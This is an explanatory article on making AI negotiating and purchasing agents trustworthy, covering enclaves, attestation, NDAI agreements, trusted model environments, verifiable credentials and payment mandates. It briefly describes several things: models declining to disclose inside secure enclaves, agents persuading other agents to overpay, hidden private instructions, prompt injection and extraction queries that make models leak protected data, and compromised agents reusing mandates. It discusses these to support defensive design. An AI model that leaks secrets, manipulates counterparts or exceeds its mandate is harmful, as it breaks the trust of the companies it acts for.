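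Hardware attestation adds much less overhead than any complete proof. According to figures Song cites, running a model in an enclave on an H100 reduces its speed by 2.9% under heavy load and by 15.4% with a single user. That makes attestation practical for everyday negotiation, where a proof that takes dozens of times as much computing as the reply would not be. Proofs are more practical for occasional audits or disputes over a large order.

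Proofs of inference have two further drawbacks for the sensor purchase. First, FlashProve and similar systems hide the model's weights but not its prompt. To check the proof, the manufacturer's agent would need to see the prompt of the supplier's agent, which contains the supplier's price floor. Song's design keeps the prompt secret, but so far only for small models. Second, a proof shows that the supplier did a calculation correctly, but not that it did nothing else. The supplier has to read the design files to run the model on them, so it could produce a valid proof and still keep a copy of the files. An enclave can prevent this if its program never lets the files out.

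### What the program and weights leave open

A commitment to weights has the same weakness as a commitment to a spending limit: the committed value may not be the one the other side expects. In the Hollow-LLM attack, a provider commits to a nominally large model whose weights are full of zeros or simple patterns, so running it takes very little computation. Song explains that a proof that the answer came from the committed weights is still valid. The manufacturer therefore needs to know that the commitment belongs to a model evaluated by someone it trusts.

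Even if the manufacturer does know this and the hardware is sound, it still doesn't know what the agent will do, because the same weights can follow opposite instructions. One supplier may tell the model to delete the files after the quotation, and another may tell it to send them to a partner. The hash of the weights is the same in both cases.

Including the instructions in the measurement removes this uncertainty, but the model's behaviour also depends on what it reads during the negotiation, and nobody can test every message it might receive. Suppose an audit certifies that the model resisted 98% of attempts to plant harmful instructions. If an attacker can try 50 times, and each attempt independently has a 2% chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

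If the supplier replaces the simple quotation program with a language model that can send email, an engineer can still check the program, the weights and the instructions against their hashes. But those hashes will be the same whether the model deletes the design files or emails them to the manufacturer's rival.

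## Negotiating inside a sealed environment

In a sealed negotiation, both companies send an agent into the same enclave. The agents can show each other everything, but the program around them releases only the result. A model that has no way to send email cannot leak files by email, whatever its instructions. The manufacturer still has to check the program, but it no longer has to predict what the supplier's model will do with the files during the talks.

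### The disclosure paradox

Suppose the supplier has also invented a calibration method that would save the manufacturer 100,000 euros. Selling it is difficult because of the disclosure paradox. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives the classic statement: the buyer does not know what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost".

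Arrow adds that the paradox disappears if the seller can control how others use the information. Patents and non-disclosure agreements are meant to provide this control, but it is hard to prove that somebody used an idea. Without such control, a buyer may offer only the average value of similar ideas. If half of the calibration methods on the market save 100,000 euros and half save nothing, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most 50,000. An inventor who could earn 60,000 from a good method elsewhere then stops offering it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes how sellers of valuable information keep withdrawing until only worthless information is for sale.

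Unlike people, software can agree to forget an idea if it decides not to buy it. *Conditional Recall* treats forgetting as a way to make a commitment credible and uses an enclave to prove that no copy survives. The earlier *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) built a simulated marketplace in which buyers' agents inspected information and forgot whatever they did not buy. Inspection led to better results, although the language models made some irrational purchases.

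Forgetting can benefit the side that forgets. In an example from Schlegel and Sun, here in euros, a customer visits a shop on two days. The most the customer would pay is the same each day and lies between 0 and 100 euros. A seller who remembers the first day charges 30 euros, then 60 if the customer bought. Customers anticipate this, and those who would pay between 30 and 60 euros don't buy on the first day. The seller earns 45 euros on average. A seller who provably forgets charges 50 euros on both days and earns 50 on average. The sensor supplier could likewise gain from deleting what it learns about the manufacturer's ceiling, because the manufacturer would have less reason to hide it.

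### How an NDAI agreement works

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, combine the enclave with AI agents to replace a non-disclosure agreement, or NDA. Their model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *ω* | Value of the idea to the buyer | 100,000 euros |
| *ω̂* | Value of the part that the seller discloses | Up to 100,000 euros |
| *α*₀ | Share of the value that the seller can earn without the buyer | 0.2 |
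| *P* | Price | 60,000 euros |
| *θ* | Seller's share of the value if they make a deal | 0.6 |
| *Φ* | Highest value that the hardware can protect | Depends on the hardware |

Without an enclave, a buyer who has seen the disclosed part can pay for it and keep *ω̂* − *P*, or use it without paying and keep all of *ω̂*, so the buyer does better by not paying. The seller expects this and discloses nothing, so the seller earns *α*₀*ω*, or 20,000 euros, and the buyer gets nothing. Economists call this hold-up. Together, the companies miss out on the 80,000 euros they could have gained from a deal.

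With the enclave, the exchange has five steps:

1. The seller learns the value of its idea.
2. Both sides decide whether to send an agent into the enclave. If either refuses, they are back in the situation above.
3. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the idea, or as much of it as the hardware can protect.
4. The seller's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent. They bargain, and each either accepts or leaves.
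5. If both accept, the enclave releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either leaves, the enclave deletes everything.

The buyer can no longer take the idea without paying. The model assumes that the agents divide the gain from the deal equally, which gives the seller a share of

*θ* = (1 + *α*₀) / 2

With *α*₀ = 0.2, the price is 60,000 euros, and each side is 40,000 euros better off than without a deal. A seller who held something back would only lower the price. Stephenson and colleagues prove that the seller therefore discloses everything if the agents make no mistakes and *ω* is no higher than *Φ*.

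Zero-knowledge proofs would work less well here, because the buyer has to know which facts to ask about. In the paper's example, a buyer looking for a forklift receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, but the product is an elephant. An agent that can inspect the product would see this without having to ask whether it drinks 40 gallons of water a day. A proof can also reveal too much. If the supplier proves that its method works without a reference instrument, its rivals learn that this is possible and may start looking for a way to do it.

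### Imperfect hardware and imperfect agents

No enclave is perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing the secret among several enclave providers. Any *k* of them can reconstruct it together, but fewer cannot. If *k* providers collude, each gains *ω*/*k* if nobody notices and pays a penalty *C* if they are caught, which happens with probability *p*ₖ. Colluding does not pay if

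(1 − *p*ₖ) · *ω*/*k* ≤ *p*ₖ · *C*

Solving for *ω* gives the highest value that the hardware can protect:

*Φ* = *k* · *p*ₖ · *C* / (1 − *p*ₖ)

Stephenson and colleagues consider a case with five providers, any three of which can recover the secret. If the probability of detection is 4.41%, *Φ* is 0.138 times the penalty. They set the penalty at 7.5 billion dollars, assuming that a detected breach would destroy a provider's entire enclave business. Secrets worth up to about 1 billion dollars would then be safe. The researchers call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc".

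The same formula gives a much lower limit for a single enclave in the supplier's own server room. If the supplier has a 0.5% chance of being caught and would lose 1 million euros if it were, the enclave protects only secrets worth up to about 5,000 euros.

If an idea is worth more than *Φ*, the seller can disclose part of it. Suppose the hardware protects 50,000 euros' worth of the calibration method, or half its value. The supplier sells that half for 30,000 euros and earns 10,000 from the rest by itself. The total of 40,000 euros is still twice what it would earn without a deal. This only works if the idea can be divided, and half of a calibration method may be worth nothing.

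The agents also make mistakes. The paper models these by having the buyer's agent offer the correct price plus or minus a random error. The seller's agent rejects any offer that is too low. Suppose ideas are worth between 0 and 100,000 euros and the correct price is 60% of an idea's value. Without a budget, the buyer's average profit falls to zero once the errors reach 40,000 euros in either direction. With a budget of 60,000 euros, the correct price of the most valuable idea, the buyer can tolerate errors of up to 60,000 euros.

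This makes the scheme look more reliable than it is. Half of the errors lower the offer, and the seller's agent rejects all of those offers, so half of the deals fail even if the errors are tiny. The buyer could avoid most of this loss by having its agent offer slightly more. If the errors never exceed 1,000 euros, adding 1,000 euros to every offer would save all the deals, and the buyer's average profit would fall only from 20,000 to 19,000 euros. A bigger problem is the assumption that errors are accidental. A seller's agent that can talk the buyer's agent into overpaying will cause errors that all favour the seller. The budget limits the damage, but the buyer could still pay 60,000 euros for a worthless idea.

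The seller's agent can mislead the buyer without lying. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows that a buyer who inspects information can still misjudge it if the seller leaves out context. In the paper's example, a buyer thinks an event has a 10% probability. One fact raises this to 40%, and a second lowers it to 20%. A seller who knows both facts, and whose pay depends on how useful the information looks, earns more by revealing only the first. The supplier's agent could similarly show excellent test results for the calibration method and not mention that the sensors drift after six months.

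Their remedy is to let the buyer's agent get more information about an offer before it decides, for example from a fact-checker. The agent must also remember what it learns for later decisions. When choosing what to eat, for instance, it needs to remember both that legumes are toxic and that boiling removes the toxins. This could work inside an enclave, but each outside source the agent consults is another way the secret could leak.

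The protection also ends when the agents agree. The enclave then releases the idea, and as Arrow observed, any buyer can destroy the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost. In the sensor purchase, an enclave can protect the manufacturer's design files from every supplier that does not get the order. But the supplier that gets it will normally need the files to make the sensors, and can still pass them on.

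### Whether agents make use of the protection

The NDAI model assumes that an agent in a secure enclave will disclose everything. But a language model computes the same way in an enclave as on an ordinary server, so its only evidence of where it is running is the text it receives. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how models respond to different evidence that they are in an enclave.

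In each run, one of 10 models played an inventor's agent selling one of 10 inventions. The agent received an explanation of the theory of NDAI agreements and instructions to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak. A buyer's agent then asked for the full technical details, and the inventor's agent replied once. Another model scored the reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed). Each combination of model, invention and one of four versions of the evidence was run five times, for a total of 2,000 runs.

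| What the agent learned about its environment | Mean disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave, and messages may leak | 0.303 |
| It is in an enclave, but it has no means of checking | 0.445 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation passes | 0.468 |
| It is supposedly in an enclave, but the attestation fails | 0.091 |

Simply telling the agents they were in an enclave raised disclosure by 0.142. A passing attestation added only another 0.023, while a failing one reduced disclosure to less than a third of its level in the version without an enclave.

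A passing attestation had a small average effect, but its effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.237 with the bare claim to 0.640 with the attestation. GPT-5.2 already disclosed most of the invention on the bare claim and hardly changed. GPT-4o's disclosure fell from 0.750 to 0.219, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell almost as steeply. At least half of the replies from these last two models disclosed nothing after a successful check. They may have used their only reply to report on the check and propose next steps. A longer negotiation would have shown whether this was the reason. The failing attestation had a much more consistent effect, with all ten models disclosing less than when told there was no enclave.

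Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models can detect danger but cannot reliably verify safety. This is discouraging for honest hosts, who gain little more trust by running real hardware than by merely claiming to. A dishonest host can easily get around the models' caution by claiming to run an enclave and offering no way to check. The agents disclosed almost five times as much when they could not check the claim as when a check failed.

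The manufacturer can solve part of this problem by having an ordinary program, rather than a language model, check the attestation and hand over the design files only if it is valid. An agent in an unprotected environment would then have nothing to leak. But the program cannot make an overcautious agent speak openly inside a sealed environment, and a deal may depend on this.

None of the agents in the experiment ran in an enclave, and the attestation was a short invented text. Bottazzi and Park argue that this makes little difference because a model receives only text. A real enclave would also have prevented them from reading the replies. A more serious limit is that they use disclosure to measure trust. An agent might believe the enclave is secure and still withhold details because it wants to hear an offer first, as many human negotiators would. The first version also warns of leaks, so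 0.303 does not measure what an agent would disclose if nobody mentioned security.

The idea for the experiment came from an earlier trial with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. Bottazzi and Park had language models play it with ordinary negotiations and with NDAI-style ones, which left no record if they failed. The protected players formed fewer and weaker alliances, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly, although Bottazzi and Park had expected them to form more alliances. They give no figures for this trial. They suspect that the models did not recognise the protection, which led them to test it separately. Another possible explanation is that alliances in Diplomacy often grow out of vague understandings, which are lost if the game deletes every conversation that doesn't end in a formal pact.

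### A shared model that compares items by meaning

In an NDAI agreement, each side sends its own agent. The two companies can also put a single model in the enclave and let it read both sides' secrets. This would help identify differently worded contract clauses that mean the same thing, which private set intersection cannot do.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a model in this way as a trusted third party. The parties agree on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. To find out which of two people is richer, for example, they could allow only whole numbers as input and only "first" or "second" as output. The model must not retain anything between uses. The paper acknowledges that the guarantees are weaker than cryptographic ones because they depend on the model's behaviour, not on a mathematical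 proof.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built and tested such a system. In one of their examples, two banks hold private lists of suspicious accounts. One list includes a "shell company routing funds", and the other a "front business with pass-through transfers". No words match, but the model should report that both banks have seen shell companies, without describing either account. It works like this:

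1. Each party sends its list to the enclave in encrypted form.
2. The model compares the lists according to an agreed prompt.
3. A second model, the monitor, checks whether the answer reveals a protected item, even in other words.
4. If it does, a third model rewrites the answer to remove the item.
5. The hardware signs hashes that tie the answer to the models, the prompt and the lists.

Duddu and He also trained the main model to resist attempts to extract the lists. During training, they altered its internal calculations to make a leak as likely as possible, then adjusted the model until it stopped leaking. The system also pads every answer to a fixed length, since a longer calculation could reveal that the lists have more in common.

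The researchers tested three small models on short Wikipedia articles from 14 categories. Each party held a set of articles, and the model had to name the categories that appeared in every set. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect result and falls when the model misses a shared category or names a wrong one. For the leakage test, they wrote queries designed to make the model reveal protected items.

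| Model | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended | Leaks under attack, undefended | Leaks under attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.684 | 0.671 | 100% | 2% |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.778 | 0.638 | 99% | 4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.684 | 0.689 | 49% | 3% |

The results without defences show that an enclave alone is not enough to protect secrets. The hardware kept the computer's operator out, but the other party could still ask the model for the secrets. Even harmless questions caused leaks in 6 to 21% of cases. The defences reduced leaks to a few per cent, and only one of the models lost substantial accuracy.

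An accuracy of 0.64 to 0.69 is too low for contract terms. A model would score in this range if about a third of the matches it reported were wrong and it missed about a third of the real ones. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters because all the models in the system had to fit on one graphics processor. Larger models would probably do better.

The leakage figures are also lower bounds. A detection tool chose the protected items by looking for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers, and the test counted only leaks of those items. The test therefore provides little evidence about leaks of a price floor or an unusual warranty clause. In the set comparison, the monitor missed 5 to 25% of the leaks it should have caught.

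Companies can reduce this risk by restricting the output, as Shumailov and colleagues suggest. If the enclave releases only "compatible" or "incompatible" for each clause, the model cannot quote the supplier's terms, although repeated questions could still reveal them gradually. A harder problem is that both sides need to know which model they are trusting. If its weights are public, either side can practice attacks on its own copy, as it could with a public guardrail.

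The checks are slow, but the delay is acceptable for a large order. The monitor adds 8.6 seconds to each answer, and a rewrite adds another 29.4 seconds. Attestation adds less than 0.2% to the computing time. Duddu and He cite a cryptographic system that keeps the inputs secret without special hardware but takes about five minutes per token with a model of similar size.

An agreement reached in an enclave is worth little if one of the agents wasn't authorized to make it. The manufacturer can use the attestation to identify exactly which program accepted 10.50 euros per sensor, but anyone could have loaded that program into the enclave while claiming to act for the supplier.

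## Credentials and signed mandates: who vouches for an agent

An agent can show that it acts for the supplier by presenting a signed statement from someone the manufacturer already trusts. But such statements can be confidential too, and if the two sides are strangers, each may want to see the other's first.

In 2000, the computer scientists William Winsborough, Kent Seamons and Vicki Jones proposed automated trust negotiation. Each party holds signed credentials and attaches a rule to every sensitive one, setting out what the other side must show first. Programs then release the credentials in turn. In the sensor purchase, this could go as follows:

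1. The manufacturer's agent asks for the supplier's waterproofing certificate. The supplier shows it only to registered companies, so its agent asks for the manufacturer's company registration.
2. The manufacturer shows its registration only to members of a trade association, so its agent asks for proof of membership.
3. The supplier's membership is not secret, and its agent shows it.
4. The manufacturer's agent shows the registration, and the supplier's agent shows the certificate.

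An eager agent releases each credential as soon as that credential's release rule allows, which is quick but reveals more than the deal requires. A more careful agent exchanges requests first and releases only what the other side needs. The requests can also reveal secrets. An agent that responds to a request for a military clearance by asking for something in return probably has one, unless it responds the same way when it doesn't. The agents also get stuck if each insists on seeing the other's credential first. Later cryptographic methods break some of these deadlocks, for example by encrypting a message so that only the holder of a certain credential can read it.

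Trust negotiation never became common, but current standards provide the credentials it needs.

### Identifiers and credentials

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its owner creates without asking a central authority. It points to a document that lists the owner's public keys. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent two keys. The agent signs everyday messages with one, and the person or company that controls the agent keeps the other for changing the document. If someone steals the everyday key, the controller can replace it without changing the identifier.

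A DID by itself shows only that an agent controls a key, and a fraudster can create one as easily as the supplier can. The connection to a company comes from a verifiable credential, in which an issuer signs claims about the holder. When the supplier's agent presents one, the manufacturer's agent sends a nonce and makes five checks:

- The holder's signature is valid and covers the nonce.
- The issuer is on the manufacturer's list of trusted issuers.
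- The issuer's signature is valid.
- The credential belongs to this agent and not to another one.
- It has not expired.

The supplier can issue its agent's credential itself by publishing a DID on its website and signing the credential. The manufacturer then has to trust that the supplier controls the website.

### Showing only part of a credential

Suppose the supplier signs a credential with three claims about its agent, and the agent wants to show two of them. A format called SD-JWT (Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens) makes this possible with hashes. For each claim, the supplier picks a long random number, called a salt, and hashes the salt and the claim together. It signs only the list of hashes, then gives the agent the signed list along with the claims and salts. The values below are invented and shortened:

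| Claim | Salt | Hash in the signed list | Shown to the manufacturer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells for the supplier | 7f3a… | c41e… | Yes |
| Largest order: 10,000 sensors | b208… | 19d7… | Yes |
| Lowest price: 10 euros | e95c… | 6a02… | No |

The agent sends the signed list and the first two claims with their salts. The manufacturer's agent checks the signature, hashes each claim with its salt and finds the result in the list. It can see that there is a third claim but not what it is. The third claim's salt keeps it from guessing the price, just as the random number protected the sealed bids.

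With SD-JWT, an agent can reveal a claim completely or not at all. To prove that 10.50 euros is above the floor without revealing the floor, it needs a zero-knowledge proof.

The agent also presents the same signed list every time, so two customers who compare their copies can tell that they dealt with the same agent. BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, prevent this. In slightly simplified form, the issuer combines the claims *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ with fixed public points on an elliptic curve:

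*B* = *P* + *m*₁*H*₁ + *m*₂*H*₂ + *m*₃*H*₃

It then uses its secret key *x* and a random number *e* to calculate

*A* = *B* / (*x* + *e*)

The signature is *A* together with *e*, and the agent never shows it. For each customer, the agent multiplies *A* by a new random number and proves in zero knowledge that the result comes from a valid signature on the claims it shows and others it hides. These proofs have no recognisable part in common, but a company name among the visible claims would still link them.

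### One purchase with Verifiable Intent

The payments industry has chosen SD-JWT for the signed mandates that authorise agents to buy. In March 2026, Mastercard and Google introduced the Verifiable Intent format. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), presents it in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* as a way for people to know that an agent is doing what they asked and nothing more. The format is compatible with Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which sets out how agents, shops and payment companies exchange and check mandates.

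In an example from Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a customer tells an agent to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. Suppose the agent finds them for $252.

1. The customer already has a credential from a bank or other credential provider, valid for about a year. It contains the customer's email address, the last four digits of the card and the public key of the customer's phone.
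2. The phone signs two mandates, valid for between 24 hours and 30 days. One limits what the agent may buy and where, and the other limits how much it may pay and to whom. Both contain the agent's public key.
3. The agent fills the basket and signs two records, valid for about five minutes. The shop's record contains the basket, and the payment network's record contains the amount and the card. Both include the same hash of the basket, so nobody can attach the payment to different goods.
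4. The shop and the network follow the signatures back to the credential provider and compare the purchase with the customer's limits.

Mastercard calls this the autonomous mode. In the immediate mode, the customer looks at the finished basket, such as three tennis balls for $5.99, and the phone signs its exact contents and price. The agent only forwards the signed result, so it needs no authority of its own and there is no third layer of signatures. The approval lasts about 15 minutes.

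AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has the same two modes, and sends the mandates to different recipients:

| Information | Shop | Payment network |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the basket | Yes | Only a hash |
| Items the customer would accept | Only those relevant to the basket | No |
| Amount paid | Yes | Yes |
| Spending limit | No | Yes |

The last row matters when the price is negotiable. If the sensor purchase worked this way, the payment network would see the manufacturer's limit of 60,000 euros, but the supplier would not. However, AP2 lets one company play several roles, so a supplier that processes its own payments could receive the payment mandate and see the limit.

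### When the agent exceeds its limit

If the racket and balls cost $320, the agent can still sign the records, but the network's check fails, and the network must then return a signed receipt with an error. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the shop or credential provider can also return an "unresolved constraint" error, which brings the customer back to approve or reject the purchase in person.

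Ordinary code, not a language model, has to make these checks. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably stop attackers from planting instructions in the text a model reads, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

The checks cover only what a program can compare. It can enforce the amount, the payee and the shop, but under Verifiable Intent, the product's name, brand, colour and size are for information only, so a purchase may still pass if the customer wanted a red racket and the agent buys a blue one. AP2 can be stricter if the mandate lists exact product codes. In its example, the customer will accept one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks, so a basket with both pairs of shoes or no socks fails.

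All the constraints in Verifiable Intent concern the transaction itself. An individual contributor's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) proposes another group of constraints, on the agent's environment, but does not yet define any specific ones.

The agent writes the mandate that is supposed to restrict it, which is a weakness. The customer describes a task, the agent turns it into constraints, and a separate trusted screen displays them for approval. This screen cannot use a language model, so it should display the text faithfully. But if the agent writes a limit of $3,000 instead of $300 and the customer approves it without reading, every signature is still valid. The mandate proves that the customer approved the text, but the text may not match what the customer wanted.

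### Limits that cover several purchases

A single check cannot detect that an agent has used the same permission twice. Suppose a buyer's compromised agent holds a mandate for one order of sensors worth up to 60,000 euros. If it places orders for 52,500 euros with two suppliers at once, each order is within the limit, but together they cost 105,000 euros.

AP2 prohibits an agent from presenting a mandate again until it has received a rejection. This rule relies on the agent to comply, although AP2 otherwise treats the agent as a potential attacker. The credential provider or payment network could enforce the rule by counting how often a mandate is presented, but AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* says only that they "may" reject overlapping mandates.

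Recurring purchases also need a running total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a $300 monthly grocery budget. Four purchases of $80 would each fit the budget but together exceed it by $20. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, wants to solve this with shared "Intent Services". Shops and payment companies could use them to look up what the consumer authorised and whether that authority is still valid. EMVCo describes these services as a complement to Verifiable Intent for cases where permission lasts over time.

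A blockchain can also track how much of its allowance an agent has spent. In Acharya's proposed payment design, the customer's money is held in a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain and releases funds only under fixed conditions. The customer might sign a mandate for up to three units of a product at $100 each from one vendor before a certain date, or the contract could allow $10 a day for cloud services and require personal approval for anything more. Since every payment goes through the contract, the agent cannot spend the same allowance twice.

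The contract also leaves a permanent record that links each payment to its authorisation. It can check that the money went to the right vendor, but not what the vendor delivered. Acharya acknowledges that an agent could act undesirably within its permitted scope.

### Where the standards stand

The credential formats are more mature than the payment schemes that use them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) calls its finished standards Recommendations, and the IETF publishes its own as numbered documents called RFCs.

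| Standard | Body | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised identifiers 1.0 | W3C | Recommendation, July 2022 |
| Verifiable Credentials 2.0 | W3C | Recommendation, May 2025 |
| SD-JWT | IETF | RFC 9901, November 2025 |
| BBS signatures | IRTF, the IETF's research counterpart | Still a draft at the end of 2025 |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard | Draft 0.1, spring 2026 |
| AP2 | FIDO Alliance, originally Google | Version 0.2 |
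| Digital Payment Credential | EMVCo | Draft, public review until 23 July 2026 |
| Agentic Payments Framework | EMVCo | Draft, comments until 30 September 2026 |

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, where two working groups are to continue standardising it. The Digital Payment Credential is a separate project that EMVCo hopes will make verifiable credentials usable for card payments worldwide.

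Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, deals with an earlier stage of the purchase. The agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the signature covers the shop's address, the time and whether the agent is browsing or paying. The shop can then tell an approved shopping agent from other bots, many of which it may want to block. The signature alone does not show what the customer authorised the agent to buy.

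### What a mandate shows about the other side

A mandate is evidence about the relationship between a principal and its agent. In the racket purchase, it shows the shop that the customer allowed the agent to spend the money. The mandate protects the customer from the agent, and the shop from a customer who later denies the order, but it gives the customer no evidence that the shop will send the racket.

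Under AP2, the shop also provides some evidence by signing the basket before the agent pays. *AP2 Mandates*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for online shopping, requires the checkout mandate to include this signature, so the buyer's side signs both the terms and the shop's signature. The shop cannot later claim that it offered a different price. But its signature is still only a promise to deliver, and if the shop breaks that promise, the customer has good evidence for a dispute but not the item they bought.

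Verifiable Intent and AP2 both leave dispute resolution out of scope, though Fourez expects the audit trail to help settle disputes quickly and fairly.

These mandates authorise only buyers, which leaves another gap in the sensor purchase. AP2 lets a shop use an agent, but has no mandate that shows what the shop allowed that agent to sell. If the supplier's agent offers 10.50 euros, the signature on the basket shows that someone with the supplier's key accepted this price. That may be enough for the manufacturer, but the supplier has to make sure that its agent cannot use the key to sign an offer of 5 euros.

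Neither side's mandate covers the design files. The manufacturer's mandate could let its agent send the files only to this supplier, but it does not bind the supplier.

### Agent cards and signed capabilities

Before any of this, the manufacturer's agent has to find a suitable supplier. Under Agent2Agent, it reads agent cards, which typically contain an agent's name, web address, skills and sign-in requirements. As with the list descriptions in AP3, the agent's own side writes the card, and an optional signature shows only who wrote it. According to Xu and colleagues, the security firm Trustwave showed that a malicious agent could use its card to attract most of the available tasks without faking its identity.

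*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that third parties sign these claims. A central registry checks each agent's developer, code, operator and runtime environment before issuing it an identity card, which contains the agent's public key and the upper limit on its permissions. The agent also needs a credential from the author of each skill and the provider of each outside tool. Other agents reject any skill that requires more permissions than the card allows.

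Permissions can only shrink. The developer declares a maximum, the operator chooses some of it, and the registry signs the result. If a buyer's agent that may read catalogues, request quotations and pay creates a helper, it can give the helper the first two permissions and withhold the third. The helper's card expires no later than its parent's. When two agents meet, they may use only the permissions that both hold, minus any that the responding agent's own policy rules out:

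*S*(session) = *S*(policy) ∩ *S*(A) ∩ *S*(B)

This works better for agents that share a job than for a buyer and a seller. If the buyer's agent may request quotations and pay, while the supplier's agent may request quotations and issue them, the only permission they share is to request them. Taken literally, the formula would block both the quotation and the payment.

The skill credentials also don't fully support Zou and colleagues' claim that an agent cannot advertise capabilities it does not possess. A skill's author can confirm that the agent has the code package, but not that the agent uses it well. General labels such as "legal review" need no credential. *InterSAGE* presents a design and leaves performance measurements to later publications.

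### Checking the agent's current state

A credential may be months old, so Xu and colleagues add two checks just before the agents work together. In the readiness probe, the verifier asks the other agent to summarise a new text, look up the current date and calculate a hash of the text, all before a deadline. In the context check, both agents hash their record of the conversation. If the hashes differ, one of them has lost or changed part of it.

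The researchers tested AgentDID on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Registering an identity took 15.4 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 on the real network. A complete check took about 13.5 seconds. Confirming the identity took 6.5 seconds of that, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. The readiness probe took about as long, mostly because of the language model, and the context check took under a second. The total time stayed nearly constant with up to 50 pairs of agents running the check at once. With 50 pairs, the system completed 3.25 checks per second. A 13.5-second delay is negligible for an order of sensors but impractical for a payment of a few cents.

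Passing the probe shows that the agent is online and can handle a small task now, but not that it did the work itself, because it could have passed the task to another agent. The proof that nobody can fake readiness largely avoids this problem by defining readiness as the behaviour the verifier observes. The context check has a similar weakness, because the supplier's agent could keep an exact record of the conversation for hashing while following private instructions that are not in it.

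An issuer also tests the agent before signing a credential. To confirm which language model the agent uses, the issuer sends it a prompt and checks the reply for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the model leaves in its text. The issuer can also run a benchmark and record the score. The results may not hold later, because the operator could switch to a cheaper model after the tests.

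### Withdrawing a credential

If the supplier stops using an agent or loses control of its key, it needs to cancel the agent's credential before the expiry date. Issuers can publish a list of cancelled credentials. In W3C's version, each credential corresponds to one bit in a list of at least 131,072 bits. The verifier downloads the whole list, about 16 kilobytes before compression, so the issuer does not learn which credential the verifier is checking.

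A verifier can miss a cancellation if its copy of the list is out of date. If the supplier cancels its agent's authority at noon and the manufacturer uses a copy from that morning, the agent can still make a deal. Downloading the list for every transaction avoids this but adds delay, and a verifier that cannot reach the list has to either refuse agents that may still be authorized or accept agents that may have been cancelled.

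Short lifetimes reduce the need for cancellation. The final records in Verifiable Intent expire after about five minutes, so a thief has little time to use a stolen one. But someone who steals the agent's key can sign new records for as long as the mandate lasts. If the mandate runs for 30 days, a thief who steals the key on the second day has four weeks to make purchases within the customer's limits, unless somebody cancels the mandate or the payment network has kept count of purchases.

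Cancellation is more complicated when agents create other agents. In *InterSAGE*, cancelling an agent's identity card also cancels the cards of all its helpers, because their chains of signatures lead back to it. Otherwise, a compromised agent could create helpers whose cards would stay valid after its own was cancelled.

### Why an issuer would tell the truth

Xu et al. and Zou et al. both assume that the issuer or registry is honest and checks claims properly. Whether this is realistic depends on what the issuer gains and loses. A bank that vouches for a cardholder may have to cover fraudulent payments, so it has a reason to check who the customer is. A company that certifies agents for a fee has less reason to be strict, because its customers are the agents' operators, who prefer an easy test, and strangers bear the losses from a bad agent.

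Losing public trust can be a serious penalty for an issuer, but someone has to impose it. In 2018, the major browser makers stopped accepting website certificates from Symantec, once one of the largest paid issuers, after discovering that it had issued some without proper checks. They could do this because a few browsers serve almost all users. Agents have no comparable gatekeeper yet, so each company has to maintain its own list of trusted issuers.

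Under AP2, the company that provides the agent can sign the mandate on the customer's behalf, in place of a signature from the customer's own key. The shop then has only the provider's word that the customer agreed, and a provider that earns a commission on every sale benefits from interpreting customers' approval broadly.

Even an honest issuer can certify only what it can check. An auditor could confirm that the supplier encrypts its customers' files and that nobody has reported a leak in five years. This would help the manufacturer, but the auditor would not know whether a rival manufacturer had since offered the supplier 3,000 euros for the design files.

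## What the checks reveal despite the cryptography

Each technique described so far protects a particular secret, such as a price limit or a list of delivery weeks. A counterpart can still learn from the answers it receives, their timing, and a refusal to answer. Knowing what agents reveal when they talk without cryptography helps us judge how serious these leaks are.

### What agents reveal in conversation

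In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had AI assistants schedule meetings. In each game, five agents each managed a private calendar with 16 time slots, and they had to arrange five meetings of three agents each. They negotiated in ordinary language, then every participant booked a slot, and the meeting failed if the slots differed. After each meeting, the researchers asked the agents how their beliefs about when the others were busy had changed. An agent's leakage score is the total amount the other four correctly learned about its calendar, measured in slots, minus five slots for the information that scheduling requires.

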